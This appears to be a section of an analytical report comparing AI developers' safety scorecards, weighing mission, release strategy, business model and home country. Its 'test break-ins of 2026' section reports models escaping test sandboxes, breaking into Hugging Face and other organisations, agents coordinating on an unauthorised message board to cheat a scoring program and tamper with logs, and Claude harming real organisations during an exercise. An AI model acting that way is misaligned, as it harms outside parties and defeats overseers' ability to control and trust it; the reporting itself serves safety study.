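The other places in the ranking vary widely in how secure they are. Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta overall, so it would have to lose 4.14 points in one domain to fall to fourth, which is more than its best domain grade, a B-, is worth. Alibaba Cloud would draw level with Z.ai by gaining just 0.06 points in one domain. If five reviewers graded that domain, Alibaba Cloud would gain that much if one of them gave it a C instead of a C-.

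In the permutation tests, the results for Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the top places, which are fairly secure. The result for the list that includes xAI depends on xAI being seventh. If xAI gained a little over 1.3 points in one domain, it would overtake Alibaba Cloud, and the chance would fall from 7 in 126 to 4 in 126 without any change in the companies' founding missions.

### The test break-ins of 2026

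Soon after evidence collection for the index ended, several developers revealed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI let outside investigators study what its models had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate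 test environment. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own tests. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases where Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected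 to the internet by mistake.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

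Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

The developers in these reports are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which hold the top four places in the index. If the nine companies were ranked at random, these four would take the top four places 1 time in 126. Taken at face value, break-ins are associated with good safety grades about as strongly as a sample of nine companies allows. A more likely explanation is that these companies have very capable models, give them difficult hacking tests, and look for problems afterwards. A developer that never ran such tests, or never read the records, would have no break-ins to report.

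The number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how thoroughly it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test, and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Comparable figures don't exist for all nine developers, so nobody can work out which company's models break in most often per test.

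The number of incidents therefore reveals little about the effect of a mission, but how quickly companies detected them may reveal more. OpenAI took a week to learn of its break-in, while Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. By this measure the developer with the clearest safety mission did worse, though a hack involving many agents over several days against a well-known company is easier to notice than a single test gone wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and the models' tendencies to rationalise and to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had some warning, because it had already described both tendencies in earlier safety reports.

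The index also missed the January incident, because nobody knew about it by June 3. Including it probably wouldn't have changed the ranking. Major safety incidents are one of nine indicators in the current harms domain. With equal weights, the difference between an A+ and an F on that indicator would change a company's overall score by 0.08 points, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Reviewers can weight the indicator more heavily or lower Anthropic's grades elsewhere too, but they would presumably treat OpenAI the same way. Anthropic would lose first place only if its grades across all six domains fell by a total of 2.28 points more than OpenAI's.

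The comparison is also difficult because companies influence one another. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's public disclosure, then urged other laboratories to do the same. Its own disclosure in July may have resulted as much from OpenAI's example as from its mission.

### Getting more out of nine cases

One way to check a result from a small sample is to leave out one company at a time. Anthropic scores 1.56 points above the average of the other eight companies. The gap stays between 1.45 and 1.73 when any one of those eight is left out, so no single rival is responsible for it. Leaving out Anthropic makes the comparison impossible, because no company with a clear safety mission remains.

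The same check makes more difference among the American-owned developers. Anthropic is 1.10 points above the other four, but xAI's low score accounts for more than a quarter of that gap, and leaving xAI out reduces it to 0.79. Against just OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two closest to Anthropic in capability and business model, the gap is about 0.5. The choice of comparison companies therefore changes the gap much more than removing any one company does in the full ranking. The 0.5 gap may not be the best estimate of the mission's effect, though, because OpenAI has a partial claim to a safety mission itself, and Anthropic's place at the frontier may be partly a result of its mission.

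Bayesian methods offer a different kind of help. An analyst first writes down a belief about the size of the effect, called a prior, and then adjusts it in proportion to how informative the evidence is. Take the gap of 1.10 among American-owned developers. The other four companies' scores vary so much that the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.8, meaning that differences of that size between one company and the average of four others would be common without any mission. Suppose a sceptic's best guess is that a mission has no effect, and the sceptic is about 95% sure that the true effect is between −1 and +1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual formula for combining the two is:

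new estimate = prior estimate + w × (observed gap − prior estimate), where w = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.28

The sceptic's estimate rises from 0 to 0.31, and the probability that the mission helps at all rises from 50% to 77%. A believer who is equally confident but starts from an effect of 1.0 barely moves, to 1.03. The two began one point apart and are still 0.72 apart after seeing the same scores, so data from nine companies can do little to settle their disagreement.

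This calculation also attributes the whole gap to the mission. If the sceptic thinks Anthropic's money and talent would have put it 0.5 points ahead anyway, only 0.6 points are left to explain. The estimate is then 0.17 and the probability about 65%. The scores can't show whether 0.5 is the right amount to subtract. The method is useful because people who disagree have to write such numbers down and can then argue about them.

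In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticised this type of reasoning in studies that compare a handful of countries or revolutions and conclude that whatever the successful cases share must be the cause. The reasoning works only if causes always produce their effects, researchers measure the cases without error, there is just one cause, and causes don't depend on each other.

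AI developers meet none of these conditions. A mission could make good practice more likely without guaranteeing it, just as smoking causes cancer even though many smokers never get it. So xAI's F doesn't show that missions don't work, even though its founder had warned about AI. Nor does Google DeepMind's third place without a stated safety mission, which shows only that there are other ways to get a decent grade, such as having Google's resources. Measurement error is also large enough to matter, since one reviewer giving a C instead of a C- could decide which company comes fifth.

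Lieberson's point about causes that depend on each other is probably the hardest to deal with. A mission might matter only in a company that can afford testing teams, or only where the law doesn't already require the same things. Testing this would require companies with every combination of traits. Five yes-or-no traits (a safety mission, American ownership, closed models, a place among the leading developers and plenty of money) make 32 combinations, and nine companies can cover at most nine of them. The index has no Chinese developer with a safety mission, for instance, and no safety-founded developer that mainly releases open models.

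## Scorecards that rank the same developers differently

There are so few developers that it helps to compare them in several areas of their work. Anthropic's founders worried mostly about the catastrophes that very capable AI might cause. If that worry still shapes the company, Anthropic should be furthest ahead in areas like testing for dangerous abilities and closer to average in areas like privacy. If it does well because it has money and competent managers, its lead should be about the same in every area.

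Three groups of researchers have scored developers on narrower subjects than the Future of Life Institute does. Anthropic comes first in one of their rankings, fourth in another and behind OpenAI in the third.

### Safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of safety frameworks. It scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others that made the promise, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one.

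The researchers used 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject as well as possible. Vague wording like "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally:

- Identifying risks: whether the company looks for known and unknown dangers and works out how each could lead to harm.
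- Analysing risks: whether it says how much risk it will accept and which test results would require action.
- Treating risks: which safeguards it promises and how it will check that they work.
- Governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Median of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 16% |
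| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 18% |

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, came last with 8%. Anthropic came first only because of its governance score, which was 14 points higher than OpenAI's. It was also 3 points ahead in treating risks but 6 and 7 points behind in the other two groups, so its average was 1 point higher. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

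Anthropic earned its governance score partly because a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must approve important decisions about training and releasing models. It also sends its risk reports to a trust separate from its board, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI relies more on committees. It scored 90% for a standing group of safety advisers, against Anthropic's 10%, and 90% for a board committee on safety, against Anthropic's 25%.

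Founders can choose structures like these when they set up a company, so a mission could plausibly affect governance. But a company doesn't need a safety mission to get a good governance score. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi without one, came second in governance with 38% and third overall with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which suggests that a company can also score well for its written framework by getting help from people who know the criteria.

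Anthropic scored less than 10% on stating how much risk it would accept, compared with 22% for Meta and 13% for xAI. It tied with OpenAI, Meta and xAI at 50% on promising to halt development if safeguards fall short. xAI's framework is the most lopsided of the five. It contains the most detailed description of how someone might misuse AI to cause mass harm, but very little about what xAI would do to prevent it.

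SaferAI's mid-2025 scores for five developers show a similar pattern. Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), with 48%, and lowest in its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), with 26%. Meta led the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) with 33%, but scored 23% in the December study. A 10-point change makes a 1-point lead look unimportant, whether Meta's framework got worse or the scorers read it more strictly.

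The December scores are also for an old version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version on February 24, 2026 with a substantially different one, which GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the figures here reflect the promises companies were making in 2025.

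### Transparency and promises to the White House

A safety mission seems to matter much less for general openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and economic effects. IBM came first at 95, the average was about 41, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14.

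Anthropic and OpenAI were both in a middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. Anthropic scored highest in that group, but the three companies above it (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is known for a safety mission.

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI did. Wan and colleagues found only two things that OpenAI disclosed and Anthropic didn't: a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in AI systems, and a policy on how long the company keeps users' data. Anthropic might have scored higher still if it had reported on its own practices when the researchers asked, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did. Companies that sent reports scored considerably higher, but the researchers had to collect Anthropic's information themselves.

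Openness also declined that year. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers have changed many of the questions since then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic lost 5 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Amazon, which has no safety mission, lost only 2.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept eight promises to the US government. Fifteen companies made the promises in 2023, and Apple did in 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%.

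The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Six companies picked at random from the 16 would be exactly the top six 1 time in 8,008. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches a ranking for patterns will find some. Even so, forum membership fits this ranking much better than a safety mission does. The members are also large or well-funded, and companies get credit on most of the questions for having a programme of some kind, which is easier with more staff.

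Wan and colleagues scored five of the forum's members, and all five ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being unusually open. That would explain why the same companies did well on promises they had made in public and only moderately on disclosures they had not promised.

The yes-or-no format hides differences in quality. A company with three safety researchers could get the same point for advancing AI safety research as one with three hundred. The scores separate companies more clearly on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

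### The domains of the 2026 index

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, but by very different amounts. If we convert the letter grades to points, its lead over OpenAI is 1.0 in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks. Both companies have a D+ in existential safety and a C+ in risk assessment, the one domain where the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead.

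Anthropic has a clear lead over OpenAI in every domain except existential safety and risk assessment, the two closest to what its founders worried about. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a mission to prevent catastrophe. The result would fit better if OpenAI also counted as a company founded for safety, but Google DeepMind, whose stated purpose wasn't safety, is close behind in both domains, with a D and a C+. All three companies are near the front of the AI race and have the money and staff to run difficult tests.

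Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme (secretly pursue their own goals) and whether they can do AI research by themselves. But a company that is very worried about a risk may still prefer to study it alone, and reviewers complained that Anthropic had no independent audit of its tests and used few outside testers.

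The gaps between developers in single domains change quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI was ahead on current harms, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a C+ for their frameworks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

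Anthropic's grade for its framework then rose to a B-, even though the company had dropped one of the framework's most important promises, to pause unilaterally. Reviewers credited the framework for its detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews.

### Where safety-branded developers lead and trail

The table shows how the five American-owned developers rank on six kinds of conduct. The first four rows come from the scorecards. The last two are rougher because nobody has published a full ranking for those kinds of conduct.

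| Kind of conduct | Compared with | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks (SaferAI, overall) | 12 companies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 (tied) | Anthropic |
| Governance (SaferAI) | 12 companies | 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Testing (2026 index, risk assessment) | 9 companies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | OpenAI |
| Transparency, including training data (Wan and colleagues, overall) | 13 companies | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 12 (tied) | IBM |
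| Privacy (disclosing how long it keeps data) | Each other | Behind OpenAI | Ahead of Anthropic | | | | |
| Military use (strength of stated limits) | Each other | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anthropic |

The grades in testing are close, with the top three developers all at C+. Google DeepMind does far better in testing than in governance, where SaferAI ranked it tenth of twelve. Its governance rank is low partly because its framework often describes what the company may do rather than what it will do. For the same reason, SaferAI ranked its framework as a whole just behind Meta's, although the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta.

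The only direct privacy comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI here is the missing policy on keeping data, which is weak evidence. Some of the worst known privacy lapses happened at other developers. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. A Chinese government agency said Z.ai's chatbot collected more information than users had agreed to.

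The order for military use depends on what one counts. It reflects how firm the companies' stated limits are:

- Anthropic refuses to let its models be part of mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.
- OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract after public criticism.
- Google says it supports similar limits but did not publicly demand guarantees.
- Meta asks governments to use its models ethically and within international law.
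- xAI emphasises what its models can do for soldiers and says little about limits.

Counting military work itself would make Anthropic look worse. It began supplying models to American defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir in November 2024, earlier than some rivals. Anthropic was also the only company whose grade the reviewers explicitly tied to its military work. They mentioned a reported link between Claude and a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link.

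Medical researchers sometimes check a result with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. If patients who take a heart drug also have fewer car accidents, they were probably more careful to begin with. Disclosure of training data could serve as a negative control here, because it has little to do with preventing catastrophe. Anthropic discloses at least as much about its training data as OpenAI does, and overall it ranks above Google and Meta too. Part of its advantage may therefore come from something more general than worry about catastrophe, such as good management or a habit of publishing. The control is imperfect, since a safety mission could also create that habit.

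### Who wrote the criteria

Anthropic may also rank well because the scorecards measure things it helped to invent. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. Twelve developers now have such a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An index that devotes a whole domain to frameworks favors the company with the most practice at writing them. It also disadvantages companies whose governments require safety checks in some other form, as China's does.

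Some of the criteria look as if they could have come from Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for saying how often it will test its models, because it set both a time limit and a limit on added computing power, which no other company did. But if SaferAI had modelled its criteria on Anthropic in general, Anthropic would have scored much more than 34%. It scored zero for having a management committee on risk, which is standard in other dangerous industries.

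Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the 2026 index would stay at about 0.38 points if the frameworks domain were left out. It would fall to about 0.22 if governance were left out too. Favourable criteria for frameworks therefore can't explain why Anthropic comes first, though the size of its lead depends a good deal on how much weight governance gets.

The Future of Life Institute also took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both rankings, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scorecards were independent.

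A good reply to the complaint about criteria is that a standard is valid if meeting it makes people safer, whoever met it first. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. A safety test that gave points for such belts would have favoured Volvo at first, and rightly, because the belts save lives. The companies in SaferAI's study could also reach 54% just by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion, so Anthropic isn't the only company that can meet the standard.

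Crash statistics showed that seat belts work, but no similar evidence exists for safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a better framework means less risk. That's reasonable given how other industries manage danger, but nobody has shown that AI companies with higher framework scores cause less harm.

Even if a scorecard used a perfectly valid standard, comparing developers would be difficult because one developer's policies can affect another's score. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so Anthropic's early policy may have helped raise its rivals' scores.

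### Published promises and actual conduct

Like the 2026 index, these scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and took them at face value, so a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them would still get a high score.

xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. An earlier draft of the framework had set limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking, and the final version, which xAI published a month later, left the limits out. OpenAI's high score for its safety advisers comes with a similar caveat, because its leaders can make decisions without them. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute marked the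 company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Disclosure can also lower a company's score. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers who, it said, worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets. It banned the accounts and published a report. The institute now includes the attack in the list of incidents it gives its reviewers.

Rewarding disclosure may not be a bias. Publishing test results is itself a safety practice because it lets outsiders find mistakes, and a company that wants to influence its rivals has a reason to do it. But a high score for disclosure shouldn't be treated as evidence about what remains secret. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns corporate customers that a good governance score doesn't show how well a model will resist attacks.

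The research organisation FAR.AI tried to get past the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's did not. This result doesn't rely on what the companies say about themselves, and it matches the index's ranking more closely than a sceptic might expect. But the match could be chance, because two models picked at random from the four would be Anthropic's and OpenAI's one time in six.

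## Open weights, closed weights and business models

The way a developer releases its models could affect its safety grade regardless of its mission. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, and repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could ban the hackers it caught in September 2025 because they had to use its service. A company that publishes its weights can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations notes in *Beyond the binary* that other people can also retrain an open-weight model to get around its safeguards.

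One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can study the model without asking permission. Meta had trouble testing closed models in April 2026, when it compared its new model, Muse Spark, with rivals' models. It had to leave Claude out of the comparison on chemical and biological knowledge because Claude refused too many of the questions. For the same reason, it used open-weight models as the comparison in a test of whether models would help trick people into giving up information.

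Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also shows how much easier it is to make a safety case for a closed model. Without safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model "high risk". It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to deter persistent misuse and look for worrying patterns in users' behavior over time. With these safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model. The monitoring works only if people use the model through Meta. Meta also skipped tests of what would happen if someone retrained the model to do harm, since users didn't have the weights.

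Some of the grading criteria directly favour closed models. The Future of Life Institute looks at whether a model's safeguards survive retraining and whether the company watermarks AI-generated content, and people who download a model can often remove both protections. But under equal weighting, moving from an F to an A+ on both indicators would raise a company's overall score by only 0.16 points, while Anthropic leads Meta by 1.34. If release strategy has a large effect on grades, that effect must come mostly from differences in what companies do, not from the criteria.

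Meta and IBM, two of the companies that scored zero on the White House promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", were publishing the weights of their main models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring such promises to each company's business. The criterion still makes some sense for an open developer, because someone could steal a model before the company had finished testing it or adding safeguards.

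### Open developers in the transparency index

In the 2025 transparency index, developers with closed weights disclosed less on average than those with open weights, which is evidence against the idea that closed weights go with better practice in general. Wan and colleagues sorted the 13 companies by whether their flagship model's weights were open and by business model. Companies counted as selling to both markets if they had a consumer app on Google's app store and a paid service for developers, and to one market if they had only one of these.

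| Scores out of 100 | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to businesses | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 | Writer 72, Amazon 39 |
| Sells to both | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, xAI 14 |
| Sells to consumers | Meta 31 | Midjourney 14 |
| *Average* | *50.0* | *34.9* |

The open developers lead by 15 points, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. The other three (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) average 29.7, below the closed developers' 34.9. That comparison is a little unfair, since it removes the two best open developers but keeps Writer, the best closed one. Without Writer, the closed average falls to 29.6, almost the same as that of the three open developers.

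The original lead isn't strong evidence either, because five companies picked at random from the 13 would average 50 or more about 15% of the time.

Release strategy is more clearly connected to what companies disclose. The next table compares the three best-known open developers with the three closed developers at the top of the 2026 safety index.

| Share of points earned | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
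|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 75% | 8% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards and how well they work | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring and reporting after release | 10% | 57% |

Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and design, so an open developer gives away little by publishing them. But the weights don't include a record of the company's safety tests, and the three open developers published little about those. Two of the three are Chinese, which could also explain the pattern. Meta's scores on the four rows (75%, 20%, 0% and 29%) are much closer to those of the Chinese companies than to those of its American rivals, though.

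Changes over time don't clearly show whether closing a model's weights lowers a company's score. Mistral's flagship was open in the 2024 edition and closed in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company. It stopped disclosing anything about the data and computing power behind its model. Closing the weights may have contributed to the drop, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while its flagship stayed open, and both companies faced a new, stricter set of questions. Mistral had also prepared its own report in 2024 but didn't in 2025, which probably lowered its score too.

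### Companies that sell to businesses

The transparency scores track business model much more closely than release strategy. The four companies that sell only to businesses average 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two that sell only to consumers average 23. Of the 715 possible groups of four companies, only 3 (0.4%) average 68 or more. Wan and colleagues divided the companies in six ways, so one division was likely to look impressive by luck, but this result is still hard to dismiss.

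Their explanation is that business customers need to know more about a model. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, and may want to know where the training data came from before signing a contract. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe has little use for that information. In its marketing to corporate buyers, IBM advertises its openness and points out that some rival models were trained on pirated data.

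Part of the gap comes from who wrote the companies' reports for the index. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, and companies that did so averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports were written by the researchers. But Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so authorship can't explain the whole gap.

Among companies that sell to both markets, open and closed developers score almost the same, at 29 and 31. Anthropic has the highest score in this group, 18 points above the average of the other six. Neither its business model, as the index defines it, nor its closed weights can explain that lead. But Google, which has no safety founding mission, is only 5 points behind.

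Nobody has published the same breakdown for safety grades. The 2026 safety index doesn't have the data for one because it leaves out all four companies that sell only to businesses.

### Meta closes its flagship model, then opens it again

A company that changes its release strategy helps isolate the effect of that strategy, because its home country, founders and original purpose stay the same. Meta changed its strategy twice in 2026. Its 2025 flagship, Llama 4, was open. On April 8, 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a successor available only through Meta's website and app, except to a few selected partners. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Fortune (2026) noted that the model was even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and that Meta hoped to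 open later versions.

Meta loosened its restrictions in steps. It gave outside developers paid access to Muse Spark 1.1, and based its risk assessment on that access because developers could do more with the model than app users could. In August it published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). On October 15 it released Muse Spark Open, which it called "the most capable US open-weight model to date". PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, so Meta's flagship line was closed for about six months. Meta hasn't gone back to publishing everything. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* that the company still does some closed work.

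Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July edition of the safety index, whose cutoff for evidence fell in the middle of the closed period. The rise is weak evidence that closing the model made Meta safer, or even made it look safer, because Meta would probably have come fourth anyway. Its D grade in December 2025 meant a score of at least 1.0 under the institute's grade boundaries. By July, the two companies it overtook, Z.ai and xAI, had fallen below that, to 0.88 and 0.65.

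Meta's score rose by about 0.3 points at most, and many other things could explain the rise. Meta had answered the survey, expanded its safety framework and started publishing long reports on its tests, in which it promised to explain its release decisions and the limitations it was still working on. None of these changes required closed weights or a safety mission. A new team had also taken over Meta's AI work in the meantime, which could explain the changes in both its release strategy and its safety practice.

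The October release will provide a better test. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds in its framework, with a full evaluation report to follow. Meta can't monitor what people do with copies on their own computers, so it has lost some of the safeguards it relied on in April. If reviewers lower Meta's grades for testing and current harms in the next edition while its governance grade stays the same, release strategy would be a likely cause.

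### OpenAI's open models

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Because it could not recall the weights once they were published, OpenAI first retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version stayed below the level its safety framework calls "high" capability. Meta skipped this kind of test for the closed Muse Spark, so opening a model can also lead a company to test more thoroughly.

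The release came between the July and December 2025 editions of the safety index, and OpenAI ranked second in both, so publishing weights evidently didn't ruin its standing. But OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, and a company's grade depends mainly on those, so we can infer little from this case about what would happen if it opened its flagship. "Open" and "closed" do describe models better than companies, since a company can make both choices in the same year under the same mission.

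### Separating release strategy from home country

It is hard to separate the effects of release strategy and home country among the nine developers in the safety index. This table groups them by the release strategy of their flagship models in 2025 and gives their scores from July 2026. The classifications come from Wan and colleagues, except for Z.ai, which they didn't score. It is classed as open-weight because it publishes the weights of its main models.

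| | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed flagship | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, xAI 0.65 | None | Mistral 0.33 |
| Open flagship | Meta 1.32 | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | None |

Two of the six combinations have no companies, and two others have one each. The closed American developers average 1.90 and the open Chinese developers average 0.74. Meta is halfway between them, 0.58 points from each. An analyst could therefore attribute half of the gap to release strategy and half to home country.

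That result would depend entirely on Meta, whose flagship was closed when the reviewers graded it. If we count Meta as closed, every open developer is Chinese, so we can't estimate the effect of open weights while holding country fixed. Closed weights aren't enough for a good grade, because xAI and Mistral both failed.

### Why developers keep their weights closed

Closed weights can be either a means by which a safety mission makes a developer safer or a rival explanation, depending on why the company chose them. Developers have given both safety and commercial reasons. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for much of 2019 because it feared misuse. In 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping GPT-4's technical details secret.

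For 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index, Anthropic said it was withholding information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property", and didn't mention safety. Google worried about revealing trade secrets, but also that bad actors could piece together how its models work. Withholding information isn't quite the same as withholding weights, but a company that won't reveal how it trained a model for fear of competitors has the same reason not to give the model away.

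Concern about safety does not always lead to closed weights either. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from checks and balances rather than restricted access. If one AI can break into computer systems, he says, everyone should have an AI to defend theirs. OpenAI's founders also wanted to spread AI as widely as was safe. Someone who shared these views could start a company with a sincere safety mission and publish every model, although no company in the index has done this.

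Whether Anthropic closed its models purely for commercial reasons or because of its mission changes the fair estimate of its lead in the grades by only 0.22 points. Anthropic leads the average of the other eight developers by 1.56 points, which is the fairer comparison if it closed its models because of its mission. If it closed them purely for commercial reasons, it is fairer to compare it only with developers whose flagships are closed. Its lead over their average is 1.34 points, whether or not Meta is counted among them.

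How we classify Mistral matters more. It has published the weights of many of its models, and if we count it as open, Anthropic's lead over the other closed developers shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.1 points. But those other developers are all American, so the smaller lead could be due to their location as much as to their closed weights.

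## xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers: what location and law explain

Home country predicts developers' scores in the 2026 index fairly well. The five American-owned developers average 1.78 points, the three Chinese developers average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European company, scored 0.33. Differences between countries account for 53% of the variation in scores, measured by squared distance from the average. Randomly sorting the nine companies into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

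xAI is the main exception, and without it the figure would be 80%. It failed along with DeepSeek and Mistral, so the United States, China and Europe have one failing company each. The Future of Life Institute takes this to mean that poor safety is a global problem and not a regional one. But the failures show only that no location guarantees a passing grade. One in five American developers failed, compared with one in three Chinese developers and the only European one.

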